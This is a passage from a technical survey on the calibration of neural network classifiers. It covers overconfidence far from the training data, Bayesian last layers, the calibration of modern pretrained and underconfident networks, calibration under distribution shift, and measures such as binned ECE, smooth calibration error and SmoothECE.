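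With two training examples per input dimension and almost no penalty, the gap at 75% confidence peaked at 25 points when the network was just large enough to fit all its training labels. Beyond that size, adding parameters improved calibration. This improvement seems to need at least a small penalty, because without one the weights of a network that can fit all its labels would grow without limit. Choosing λ to minimize classification error removed a similar peak in the test error, but not the peak in miscalibration.

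Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the overconfidence, leaving a gap of only about 0.1 points. The best combination was to choose λ for the lowest error and then fit a temperature. This makes sense because λ can then be tuned for the weight vector's direction, while the temperature corrects its length. The random features model shows that overconfidence need not increase with the number of parameters. But its hidden layer is not trained, which Clarté and colleagues list as a limitation, along with the normally distributed data.

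Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, proved that for a linear model with normally distributed inputs, the right correction to the predictions depends on the angle between the fitted and the true weights. The larger the angle, the closer the predictions should move to the overall average. The angle can be estimated from data even when n and d are of similar size. If the labels follow a probit curve, Platt scaling converges to the same correction as the held-out set grows. No function of the model's logit then gives a lower expected squared loss or cross-entropy.

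For a symmetric curve and a true weight vector of length 1, their formula reduces to temperature scaling with

T = |ŵ| · √(1 + a² sin² θ) / cos θ

where a² is about π/8 if the curve is a sigmoid. In the example above, with length 1.3 and an angle of 33 degrees, the temperature is about 1.64, and it turns the prediction of 0.9 into 0.79. One number is enough here because the missed direction adds the same amount of random variation to every input's true logit. A deep network may know far more about some inputs than about others that receive the same logit, so its success with a single temperature remains an experimental finding.

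### Early stopping

One can also stop training before the weights grow too large, instead of shrinking them afterwards. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) analysed this in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, for linear models with at least as many dimensions as training examples. Such a model can fit every training label, however noisy, so gradient descent, which lowers the training loss by repeatedly adjusting the weights in small steps, makes the weights grow for as long as training continues.

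Like Bai and colleagues, Wu and colleagues assumed normally distributed inputs and true logistic labels. They measured the average squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities of each input, which is a stricter test than calibration. If training continues indefinitely, this distance stays above a positive constant and the expected cross-entropy is infinite. If training stops at the right time, the distance goes to zero as the number of examples grows. The right time depends on the unknown true weights, so in practice one would have to choose it using held-out data. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 dimensions, test loss and test error were low with suitable early stopping and rose once the model began to fit all its training labels.

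In *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021) proved a comparable result for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Unlike the random features model, these networks train their hidden units. For very general two-class data, gradient descent with early stopping can bring the predicted probabilities arbitrarily close to the true ones, given enough examples, hidden units and training steps. The numbers required depend on how complicated the true probabilities are.

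The theorem of Ji and colleagues extends Richard and Lippmann's hope, which rested on proper losses, to networks trained by gradient descent on finite data, provided that training stops in time. Ji and colleagues did not show that early stopping is necessary, so the theorem does not prove that a network trained to the end is overconfident. Berta and colleagues later used a two-class Gaussian model to study when training should stop.

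### Inputs far from the training data

The results so far concern new inputs of the same kind as the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied other inputs in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They proved that if almost any input x is multiplied by an ever larger number r, a ReLU network's confidence tends to 100%, whatever the network's depth. The proof needs no assumptions about the data or the training, and it has three steps.

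1. Each ReLU computes a linear function on either side of the point where it switches on. The whole network therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. As r grows, the input rx moves along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave one and come back. Since there are only finitely many, the line must eventually enter a region that it never leaves.
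3. In this last region every logit changes at a constant rate as r grows. The one with the highest rate pulls ahead of the others by an ever larger margin, so the softmax function gives its class a probability that tends to 1.

The only condition is that no two logits have the same weights in a region, which practically always holds in a trained network. Temperature scaling does not help, because dividing all logits by 2 only means that the input has to be about twice as far away to reach the same confidence. Networks whose units respond only to inputs near particular training examples do not have this problem, because far from the data all their logits tend to zero and all classes become equally likely.

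Hein and colleagues tested this by multiplying random noise images by larger and larger numbers until a network was 99.9% confident. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Pixel values have a maximum, so most of the resulting images are not valid and the theorem does not strictly apply to images. But when the researchers moved the pixel values back into the valid range, the networks were still over 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

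Even without scaling, the CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 83% on noise and 80% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 95% on its own test images. The researchers reduced this by adding noise images to the training data and teaching the network to give all classes the same probability on them. They also searched near each noise image for the one that made the network most confident, and trained on that image. Average confidence fell to 10% on noise and 26% on house numbers, with no increase in test error. On CIFAR-100 images, which look more like the training data, it stayed at 76%. The median multiplier needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3, so the network still became overconfident with enough scaling.

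ECE does not measure this kind of overconfidence, because a network can be perfectly calibrated on its test data and still make predictions with confidence near 1 on inputs that never occur there. Such confidence can be correct even far from the data. In the logistic model of Bai and colleagues, the true probability itself tends to 0 or 1 as one moves away from the origin in almost any direction. High confidence is a mistake if the pattern does not continue that far, or if the input belongs to none of the classes, as with a noise image.

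### A Bayesian last layer

Ordinary training gives each weight a single value. A Bayesian method instead considers many plausible values and averages the predictions that they lead to. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that for two classes it is enough to do this in the last layer. They replaced its weights with a normal distribution that has the trained weights μ as its mean and a covariance matrix Σ. If φ is the list of features that the earlier layers compute for an input, the averaged probability is approximately

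σ( μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) · φᵀΣφ) ).

The numerator is the network's usual logit, and φᵀΣφ is its variance under the distribution of weights. As in the analysis of Bai and colleagues, averaging the sigmoid over an uncertain logit moves the probability towards one half. Far from the data, the numerator and the square root grow in proportion to the distance, so their ratio stays bounded. In the limit, the confidence cannot exceed σ(|μ|/√(πv/8)), where v is the smallest variance that Σ gives to the weights in any direction. The predicted class does not change, because the numerator keeps its sign.

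The bound is below 1 but can be very close to it. Suppose the logit at distance r has a mean of 2r. As r grows, the confidence tends to 83% if the logit's standard deviation is also 2r, and to 99.8% if it is 0.5r.

To choose Σ, Kristiadi and colleagues used a Laplace approximation, which estimates how far the weights could move before the training loss rises noticeably. In one experiment they trained networks to distinguish two easily confused CIFAR-10 classes, then showed them noise images multiplied by 100. Average confidence was 98.9% for ordinary networks, 97.6% after temperature scaling and 50.6% with the Bayesian last layer. However, they had chosen the width of the distribution partly to keep confidence low on noise images, so the success on amplified noise is less impressive.

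A wider distribution also lowers confidence near the data. On the networks' own test images, average confidence fell from 96.3% to 76.4%. For networks distinguishing two handwritten digits, it fell from 99.9% to 79.4%. Networks rarely confuse such digits, so these were probably badly underconfident. Clarté and colleagues found a similar problem in the random features model. The Laplace approximation always lowered confidence there, which worsened the calibration of models that did not need correcting.

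The proof covers only two classes and relies on the approximate formula. In experiments with all ten digits, the last-layer method left the confidence on strongly amplified noise at 99.9%, while a Bayesian treatment of all layers lowered it to 55.6%. On CIFAR-10, though, the last-layer method did better, with a confidence of 17.4% compared with 61.8% for the all-layer treatment.

In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig traced the loose bound to the finite number of ReLUs, which lets the standard deviation of a logit grow only in proportion to the distance r, just as its mean does. They therefore added a random function to each logit, equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLUs, whose variance grows like r^3. The standard deviation then grows like r^1.5, so the mean becomes negligible in comparison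 and the confidence tends to 1/K for any number of classes K. The method needs no retraining. Near the training data the added variance is close to zero, so any overconfidence on ordinary test images remains unchanged.

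## Newer networks are calibrated, and what a theory must explain (2021 onward)

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) showed that many of the best image classifiers of the time were well calibrated. Guo and colleagues had found earlier that larger and more accurate classifiers tended to be worse calibrated. If that trend had continued, the best classifiers of 2021 would have been badly overconfident.

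### Model families in 2021

They tested 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet and 78 related image sets. Most earlier image classifiers, including ResNets, are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Among the newer families, the Vision Transformer (ViT) instead cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another, a method first used for language, while MLP-Mixer processes the patches with multilayer perceptrons alone. Both were pretrained on very large labelled image collections before their final training on ImageNet, as was a third family, BiT, which consists of ResNets.

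All three families were accurate and well calibrated. One ViT had a test error of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0%, and a larger one had an error of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%. Guo and colleagues' 152-layer ResNet had an ECE of 5.5%, though they estimated it with different bins. Values near 1% may be mostly noise. Minderer and colleagues sorted 40,000 images into 100 bins of 400. If the true accuracy in such a bin is 80%, the measured accuracy is off by 1.6 percentage points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 1%.

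CLIP, a network that learns from images paired with text, was also well calibrated for its accuracy, although it was not trained on ImageNet's labels. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 74.3% and an average ECE of 4.4% on ten more specialised image collections, for a model that was likewise not trained on their labels.

Minderer and colleagues examined whether model size or pretraining could explain the differences in calibration between families. Within most families, larger models made fewer errors but had a slightly higher ECE. At the same accuracy, ViTs were better calibrated than BiT models of any size, so size alone did not explain the differences. The amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect. For 50-layer BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, the ECEs after temperature scaling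 were 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. For a wider 101-layer model, they were 2.7%, 3.1% and 2.4%. Longer pretraining reduced the error but slightly increased the ECE.

They concluded that architecture probably matters a lot, and speculated that networks without convolutions have an advantage. Their argument is by elimination, and it is weak because the families also differed in training data and methods. For BiT, much of the improvement since 2017 seems to be in the overall level of confidence. After temperature scaling, the smallest BiT model had about the same ECE as Guo and colleagues' 152-layer ResNet, which reached 1.9%.

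### Training ECE and the generalization gap

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, looked for an explanation that would apply to any architecture. They started from an inequality that always holds:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

Training ECE is the ECE on the network's training examples, and the last term is the calibration gap. They then claimed that a network trained with cross-entropy has a training ECE close to zero, even if it still makes many errors on its training data. They also claimed that such a network's calibration gap is no larger than its ordinary generalization gap, |test error − training error|. If both claims hold, test ECE is at most about as large as the generalization gap. A network that is equally accurate on training and test examples should therefore be calibrated, even if it makes many errors.

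To control how much a network could memorise, they used CIFAR-5m, a set of about five million artificial images that a generative model produced in the style of CIFAR-10. In the main experiments, networks classified images as cars or trucks. Some networks trained on the same 10,000 images for 100 epochs and could memorise them, while others kept receiving fresh images.

A small ViT trained on a fixed set of images at first had training and test ECE below 5%, although its test error was above 20%. After about 1,000 training steps, the two ECEs diverged. Test ECE rose while test error kept falling, and the network soon gave most of its answers more than 90% confidence. By the end of training, its training error and training ECE were near zero, and its test ECE was close to its test error. The same architecture kept its test ECE at or below about 5% when trained on fresh images, so architecture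 alone does not determine whether a network is calibrated.

They repeated the experiment on fixed training sets with a ResNet, three other convolutional designs and an MLP-Mixer. In every case the calibration gap stayed below the generalization gap throughout training. The pattern was similar with all ten classes.

It is easy to see why test ECE tends to test error in a network that has fit its training set. Without weight decay or early stopping, its logits keep growing, and its confidence approaches 100% on almost every input. Nearly all predictions end up in the top bin, where the average confidence is 1 and the accuracy is 1 minus the test error. The difference between them is the test error. Take the earlier example of a two-class network with 90% test accuracy:

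| Size of every logit | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 8.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 10.0% |

The claim about the calibration gap is almost trivial for networks that have memorised their training data. If training error and training ECE are both zero, the claim only requires that test ECE not exceed test error, which is true of any network that is overconfident at every confidence level. The claim is more informative when the generalization gap is small, because it then rules out a large calibration error.

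Both claims summarize experiments. Carrell and colleagues stated them informally, for "most" settings, and said that neither always holds. Label smoothing is a clear exception. In the earlier example, where it leads to 90% confidence, a network that fits its training set has a training ECE of 10%. If its test accuracy is 97%, its test ECE is 7%, more than twice its generalization gap of 3%.

Theorists have proved related results about the calibration gap. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) shows that training and test ECE, computed with bins, are close if each statistic in a broad class describing the model's behaviour has nearly the same average on training and test data. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) bounds the difference by how much the model's outputs reveal about which examples it was trained on. Neither result guarantees much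 for a network that has memorised its training data, and neither explains why training ECE should be near zero, a question that later work on local optimality addresses.

The generalization gap might also explain the calibration of large pretrained networks, because a network that makes only a few passes over hundreds of millions of images has little chance to memorise them. But Carrell and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch, so their experiments do not test this explanation.

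### Underconfident networks

EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only family in Minderer and colleagues' study trained with label smoothing, was strongly underconfident. To check whether the two were connected, Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNets with different amounts of smoothing. Smoothing lowered the networks' confidence, and the network trained without it had the lowest ECE after temperature scaling.

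By 2025 underconfidence was no longer unusual. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older image classifiers with three newer, extensively pretrained ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. On ImageNet the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated, because their confidence was too low. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the images and had an ECE of 9.4%, while a ViT was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and the ViT's to 2.1%.

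*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger calibration error for EVA-02, a successor of EVA with about 90% accuracy on ImageNet. Its ECE was 26.2%, which a single temperature reduced to 3.0%. Overconfidence can contribute no more than the test error, about 10 points, so at least 16 points must come from underconfidence. EVA-02 is also a counterexample to the idea that test ECE is at most about as large as the generalization gap, since that gap can hardly exceed the 10% test error.

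Hekler and colleagues did not determine the cause, but they name architecture, pretraining data, augmentation (training on altered images) and regularisation as possibilities. Label smoothing and mixup are plausible causes because both can make a network underconfident, but only controlled training runs could separate their effects from those of the other changes.

The same study casts doubt on the idea that networks without convolutions are better calibrated. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the architectures to medical images: breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans. On all four tasks the convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than ViT and BEiT.

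### Calibration under distribution shift

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, as when images come from a new scanner. Minderer and colleagues studied the effects of shift using ImageNet photographs that were blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted. Both error and ECE generally rose as the corruption became more severe, but ECE rose more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families. Larger models, which were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary photographs, tended to be better calibrated on badly corrupted ones.

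An underconfident network's calibration error can even fall under distribution shift. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, the ECE of Hekler and colleagues' three newer networks was 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. For the older networks it was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher. Shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence. Suppose a network has 80% confidence and 88% accuracy. If a shift lowers these to 76% and 78%, the gap falls from 8 points to 2, although the network is less accurate.

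Temperature scaling removes this accidental safety margin. Compared with no correction, a temperature fitted on ordinary photographs raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at the second-highest level of corruption and by 3.4 points at the highest.

Artificial corruptions may not resemble the shifts that occur in practice. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts. The shifts included mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different stains, and photographs from wildlife cameras in new places. Some models started from random weights and others from foundation models, which are large pretrained networks meant to be adapted to many tasks.

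The adapted foundation models were consistently better calibrated under shift, and a separate comparison indicated that this was due to pretraining rather than size. This does not contradict the findings of Minderer and colleagues, because they compared different amounts of pretraining, all followed by training on the large ImageNet collection, while Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretraining with none.

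Without post-processing, combining label smoothing with a penalty on confident predictions worked best under shift. Among the models trained from scratch, this combination gave the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them it halved the ECE of ordinary cross-entropy. After post-processing, no training loss was consistently better than cross-entropy.

In the most effective post-processing for single models, Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the held-out data and set each photograph's target to equal probabilities for all classes. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well. With temperature scaling, the textures raise the temperature for every input, which lowers the network's confidence. This improved calibration under shift but often worsened it on familiar data. The lower confidence helps offset the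 overconfidence that shift causes, as it does in networks that are underconfident without any such adjustment.

Such a margin is not enough for severe shifts. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 networks on satellite and aerial images, training only a new last layer on each network's fixed features. On clear images, the ECE averaged 3.4% for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 3.8% for those pretrained on everyday photographs. Using random, untrained features lowered accuracy from about 84% to 74%, but the ECE was still only 3.9%, so good features matter for accuracy but are not necessary for calibration.

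Under the heaviest simulated cloud, average accuracy fell to 15% and the ECEs ranged from 32% to 82%. Temperature scaling on clear images did not prevent this. A Bayesian last layer roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. The networks' ranking by ECE on clear images was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud, but the ECEs on clear images were so similar that their order may have been mostly chance.

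Lehmann and colleagues also found that networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images became more overconfident under shift than the others. They suspect that this pretraining makes a network's features insensitive to changes in the image, so its confidence stays high when its accuracy falls, but the evidence is correlational. In medicine, pretraining on images from the same field seems to help on familiar data. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) found that it usually gave a lower ECE before recalibration.

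Shift can also mean new kinds of objects within a known class. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers on subtypes missing from their training data. Accuracy fell much more than confidence. Pretraining reduced the resulting calibration gap from 19.2 to 12.8 percentage points.

### What a theory must explain

For familiar data, a theory of calibration has to account for five observations.

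- **Small networks are often calibrated.** LeNet was fairly well calibrated on CIFAR-100 although it got almost half of the images wrong. Calibration therefore does not require a network to find the true probabilities, as in Richard and Lippmann's proof.
- **The large networks of 2017 were overconfident.** They minimised the same proper loss as LeNet, so a proper loss is not sufficient.
- **Many large pretrained networks are calibrated, although their predictions are far from the true probabilities.** No classifier can make fewer errors than one that knows the true probabilities. The ViT with a 19.4% error rate cannot have known them, since a larger ViT had an error rate of 11.8%. Yet both were calibrated.
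- **Some recent networks are underconfident.** Growing logits cannot explain this, and neither can the proofs of overconfidence in linear models.
- **One temperature usually removes most of the error, whether the network is overconfident or underconfident.** There are exceptions, such as the Swin Transformer, which hardly responded in Hekler and colleagues' tests.

The right temperature also depends on what the probabilities should match. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) compared temperatures fitted to a single label per example with temperatures that best matched the spread of answers from many people. For CIFAR-10 images, the temperatures that matched many people's answers were 1.2 to 1.3 times as high, and using the wrong temperature increased the squared loss by at most about 3%. For judging how two sentences relate, where people disagree more, they were about 2.2 to 3.5 times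 as high.

A good explanation would give conditions that distinguish these cases, preferably ones that can be checked without measuring test calibration. "Modern networks are overconfident" was a fair description in 2017 but no longer fit well by 2021. The generalization gap is a better candidate because it can distinguish networks that have memorised their data from those that have not. But it only sets an upper limit on the calibration error, and it does not predict underconfidence.

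Testing such conditions requires a sound measure of calibration error. Minderer and colleagues found that, among BiT models after temperature scaling, ECE rose with test error with some bin counts and fell with others. The number of bins could therefore determine whether a theory passes a test that uses ECE.

The theory must also be falsifiable. For example, a network trained with cross-entropy that had a generalization gap of 1% and an ECE of 10% would refute the claim that such networks are calibrated whenever the gap is small. The claim that architecture matters can't be refuted until someone specifies which property of an architecture changes calibration, and in which direction.

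## Measuring the distance from calibration (2019 to 2026)

The number of bins can change a conclusion because binned ECE only approximates exact ECE. Exact ECE is the average of |f(X) − P(Y = 1 | f(X))|, the gap between each prediction and how often the event Y = 1 happens among inputs that receive exactly that prediction. Binning replaces these frequencies with averages over inputs with similar predictions. The event can also be "the top answer is correct", with the confidence as its predicted probability.

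### What bins hide and what they add

Averaging predictions within a bin lets errors cancel. Suppose half the predictions in a bin are 0.72, and the event happens in 82% of those cases. The other half are 0.78, and the event happens in 68%. The average prediction and the overall frequency are both 0.75, so the bin looks perfect although every prediction is off by 0.10. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that, with unlimited data, binning never raises the calibration error. They also proved that, for any choice of bins, there are data on which a model has a calibration error of at least 0.49 but a binned error of zero.

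They tested how much this matters on VGG16, an older convolutional network that classified 64.3% of ImageNet images correctly. After Platt scaling, they measured the network's calibration error on 25,000 images. With 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used, the error seemed to be about 2%. Finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large. Some of the ECEs reported after temperature scaling may therefore be too low.

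Chance pushes the estimate the other way, upward, because the absolute value makes every random deviation in a bin count as positive. Even a perfectly calibrated model would therefore have had an ECE of around 1% in Minderer and colleagues' tests. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, showed that the estimate falls as the test set grows, and fastest for well-calibrated models. The measured improvement from recalibrating a network therefore depends partly on the size of the test set.

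Using more bins reduces the cancellation of errors within each bin but adds noise. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves for a squared version of ECE that the noise bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of samples. Kumar and colleagues recommended a correction from weather forecasting. Chance inflates the squared gap in each bin by the variance of the measured frequency, so the correction subtracts an estimate of that variance. With B bins, the number of samples needed then grows with √B instead of B. Because this correction doesn't prevent cancellation, they also proposed a recalibration method that replaces each output with the average output in its bin. The model then makes only B different predictions, one per bin, so errors at different predictions can no longer cancel within a bin.

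### The jump in ECE

Even with unlimited data, a tiny change in a model's predictions can greatly change its exact ECE. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* with two equally likely inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. A model that predicts 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If it instead predicts 0.49 for the first and 0.51 for the second, ECE evaluates the two inputs separately, and each prediction is 0.49 away from the true label. The ECE therefore jumps from 0 to 0.49, although each prediction moved by only 0.01.

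The squared loss falls only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.2401, but it goes from being entirely refinement error to entirely calibration error. Binning does not help much, because the result depends on the number of bins. With 15 equal bins, both predictions fall into the middle bin and the binned ECE is 0. With 10, a boundary at 0.5 separates them and the binned ECE is 0.49.

The second model separates the inputs perfectly, so a user who replaced 0.49 with 0 and 0.51 with 1 would never be wrong. This is a possible defense of the jump, but the correction depends on tiny differences between predictions, which rounding could erase. A correction like this is also available on any finite test set where no two predictions are equal, since a sufficiently irregular function can turn each prediction into the right label. On such a set, the unbinned ECE is the average of |y − f|. For predictions scattered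 closely around 0.8, of which 80% come true, this is about 0.32, although most people would call the model well calibrated.

### Distance and smooth calibration error

Błasiok and colleagues proposed instead to measure how much the predictions would have to change to become perfectly calibrated. They define the distance from calibration as the smallest average value of |f(X) − g(X)| over all perfectly calibrated predictors g. The example has only two such predictors. One predicts 0.5 for both inputs and is 0.01 away from f, and the other predicts 0 and 1 and is 0.49 away, so the distance from calibration is 0.01.

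With more inputs there are far more candidates, because every way of grouping the inputs gives a calibrated predictor that assigns each group its own frequency. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that finding the exact distance is NP-hard in general, so no fast exact method is likely to exist, though one can approximate the distance. The distance also depends on the inputs themselves, whereas most calibration measures use only the predictions and labels.

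The smooth calibration error (smCE), which Kakade and Foster had introduced in 2008, needs nothing more than these. It looks for a pattern in the residuals y − f, the differences between outcomes and predictions:

smCE = max over w of E[w(f)·(y − f)]

where E is the average over all cases. The weight function w takes values between −1 and 1 and must be 1-Lipschitz, which means that it may not change by more than its argument does. If two predictions differ by 0.02, their weights can differ by at most 0.02.

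In the example, the residuals are −0.49 at the prediction 0.49 and +0.49 at 0.51. The average is

½ · 0.49 · (w(0.51) − w(0.49)),

which is at most 0.245 · 0.02 = 0.0049. Without the Lipschitz condition, w could jump from −1 to 1 between the two predictions. The result would then be 0.49, the ECE. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, prove that exact ECE always equals this unrestricted maximum. They also show that moving the predictions by δ on average changes smCE by at most 2δ, so it cannot jump.

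When a network is overconfident at every level, the best weight is −1 everywhere, so smCE and ECE both equal the average confidence minus the accuracy. The strong overconfidence found in 2017 was therefore not an artefact of ECE. The choice of measure matters for networks with small errors in both directions, as many have after recalibration.

### How closely a measure can track the distance

Błasiok and colleagues showed that no measure based only on predictions and labels can track the distance very closely. For example, a model might predict 0.4 for half of the cases and 0.6 for the other half, while the event happens in 60% of the first half and 40% of the second. If the cases within each half are all alike, the nearest calibrated predictor always predicts 0.5, at a distance of 0.1.

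But the inputs may contain more information. Suppose the event is certain in a fifth of the first half, impossible in a fifth of the second half, and a coin flip in all other cases. The frequencies are still 60% and 40%, but swapping the predictions of only the certain and impossible cases makes the model calibrated. This moves a fifth of all predictions by 0.2, so the distance is at most 0.04. If the predictions are 0.5 ± α, the distance is α in the first situation and at most 4α² in the second, although the predictions and labels look the same in both.

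The best possible measure therefore determines the distance only up to a square. Błasiok and colleagues proved that smCE achieves this. They defined the lower distance as the smallest distance from calibration that any set of inputs could have, given the observed predictions and labels, and showed that

½ · lower distance ≤ smCE ≤ 2 · lower distance.

The true distance lies between the lower distance and four times the square root of the lower distance. A measure is called consistent if powers of the true distance bound it from above and below, up to constant factors. ECE is not consistent because a small change in predictions can make it jump. Binned ECE is not consistent because it can be zero for a miscalibrated model, and proper losses are not because a perfectly calibrated model can have a high loss.

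The guarantee is loose in practice. For an smCE of 0.01, it only places the true distance between 0.005 and about 0.57. It is more useful for limits, because a sequence of models whose smCE goes to zero must approach perfect calibration.

They found two other consistent measures. One uses a kernel, a function that gives pairs of similar predictions more weight. This measure is consistent if the weight falls exponentially with the difference between the predictions, but not if it follows a normal curve. The other, interval calibration error, is the lowest sum of binned ECE and average bin width over all choices of bins. Adding the width makes up for the errors that a bin may hide, so even with fixed bins the sum is at least as large as the distance from calibration. They advise people who must use binned ECE to add the bin width and shift the boundaries at random. With 15 equal bins, this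 adds 6.7 percentage points, more than the ECE of most recalibrated networks.

### SmoothECE

Even so, binned ECE remained the most popular measure. In *Smooth ECE*, Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023) suspected that this was partly because binned ECE can be read off a reliability diagram. They designed a consistent measure, SmoothECE, with its own diagram.

1. Compute the residual y − f for every case.
2. At each point between 0 and 1, add up the residuals, weighted by a normal curve of width σ around that point, and divide by the number of cases. Take the absolute value and integrate over all points.
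3. Repeat with different widths until the result equals σ.

As σ grows, more residuals cancel and the result falls, so exactly one width satisfies the last condition. Too narrow a curve would bring back the jump, and too wide a curve would hide real errors, as a wide bin does. Setting σ equal to the result lets errors cancel only over distances as small as the reported error. Błasiok and Nakkiran proved that SmoothECE is at least half the lower distance and at most twice the square root of that distance.

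The table compares the measures on the model that predicts 0.49 and 0.51, and on one that always predicts 0.7 for an event that happens 60% of the time.

| Measure | Predicts 0.49 and 0.51 | Always predicts 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ECE | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Binned ECE, 10 bins | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Binned ECE, 15 bins | 0 | 0.10 |
| Distance from calibration | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| smCE | 0.0049 | 0.10 |
| Interval calibration error | 0.02 | 0.10 |
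| SmoothECE | 0.06 | 0.10 |

All the measures give similar values for the second model, whose error is systematic. For the first model, even the consistent measures differ by a factor of more than ten, so the smCE of one network is not comparable with the SmoothECE of another.

The smooth reliability diagram replaces the bins with a curve that estimates how often the event happens at each prediction. The curve is thicker where there are more predictions, and a shaded band shows the statistical uncertainty. Błasiok and Nakkiran published a Python package, relplot, that computes both the diagram and the measure without requiring the user to choose any settings. Binned ECE is still the usual choice, though, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a 2026 introduction to the field, describes it as the metric that publications commonly report.

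### Later results on smooth calibration

*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) gave a simpler interpretation of the lower distance. It equals the earth mover's distance from the joint distribution of predictions and labels to the nearest perfectly calibrated distribution. To define the earth mover's distance, picture each distribution as a pile of earth spread over all possible pairs of a prediction and a label. The distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves.

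In the first example it is 0.0098. Randomly changing 49% of the 0.49 predictions to 0.51 and 49% of the 0.51 predictions to 0.49 achieves this value. The event then happens in 49% of the cases with a prediction of 0.49 and in 51% of those with 0.51, and the predictions have moved by 0.49 · 0.02 on average. Earth may also move between labels, with a penalty, but Gopalan and colleagues proved that this never lowers the total. Their result gives a shorter proof that smCE tracks the lower distance.

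They also examined the upper distance, which allows only calibrated predictors obtained by applying a fixed function to the model's outputs. Unlike the true distance, it depends only on predictions and labels. But they proved that estimating it more precisely than the square relationship allows requires a number of samples that grows at least with the square root of the number of different predictions. For a network that gives almost every input its own prediction, that is too many samples to collect.

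A low smCE does not by itself make predictions safe to act on. Suppose the model predicts 0.51 for the input with label 0 and 0.49 for the one with label 1. Its smCE is only 0.0051, but a user who bets on the event when its predicted probability is at least 0.5, and against it otherwise, loses every time. A user who does the opposite always wins. Gopalan and colleagues showed that random noise limits this harm. If noise between −σ and σ is added to each prediction, no rule applied to the noisy predictions can beat taking them at face value by more than a constant times σ + smCE/σ. With σ = 0.1, the first user loses 55% of the bets and the second loses 45%. But the noise also makes useful predictions less useful. If the model had predicted 0.49 for label 0 and 0.51 for label 1, the first user would win every bet without noise but lose 45% of them with it. Other measures, built for decisions,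 measure such losses directly.

### Many classes

Everything so far concerns yes-or-no events, including whether the top answer is correct. A user may also care about less likely answers. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis system that reports a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. The choice of treatment could depend on the 10%, but top-answer calibration only covers the 50%. One can instead check calibration for each class separately. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which temperature scaling did better than vector scaling for the top answer but worse by a class-by-class measure.

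Full calibration concerns the whole list of probabilities. Even with every probability rounded to a multiple of 0.1, there are 11 possible lists for two classes, 92,378 for ten and over 40 trillion for a hundred, which is more bins than any test set can fill. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error* (2025) cites a proof that, for a natural definition of the distance from calibration, even testing whether a model is perfectly calibrated takes a number of samples exponential in the number of classes.

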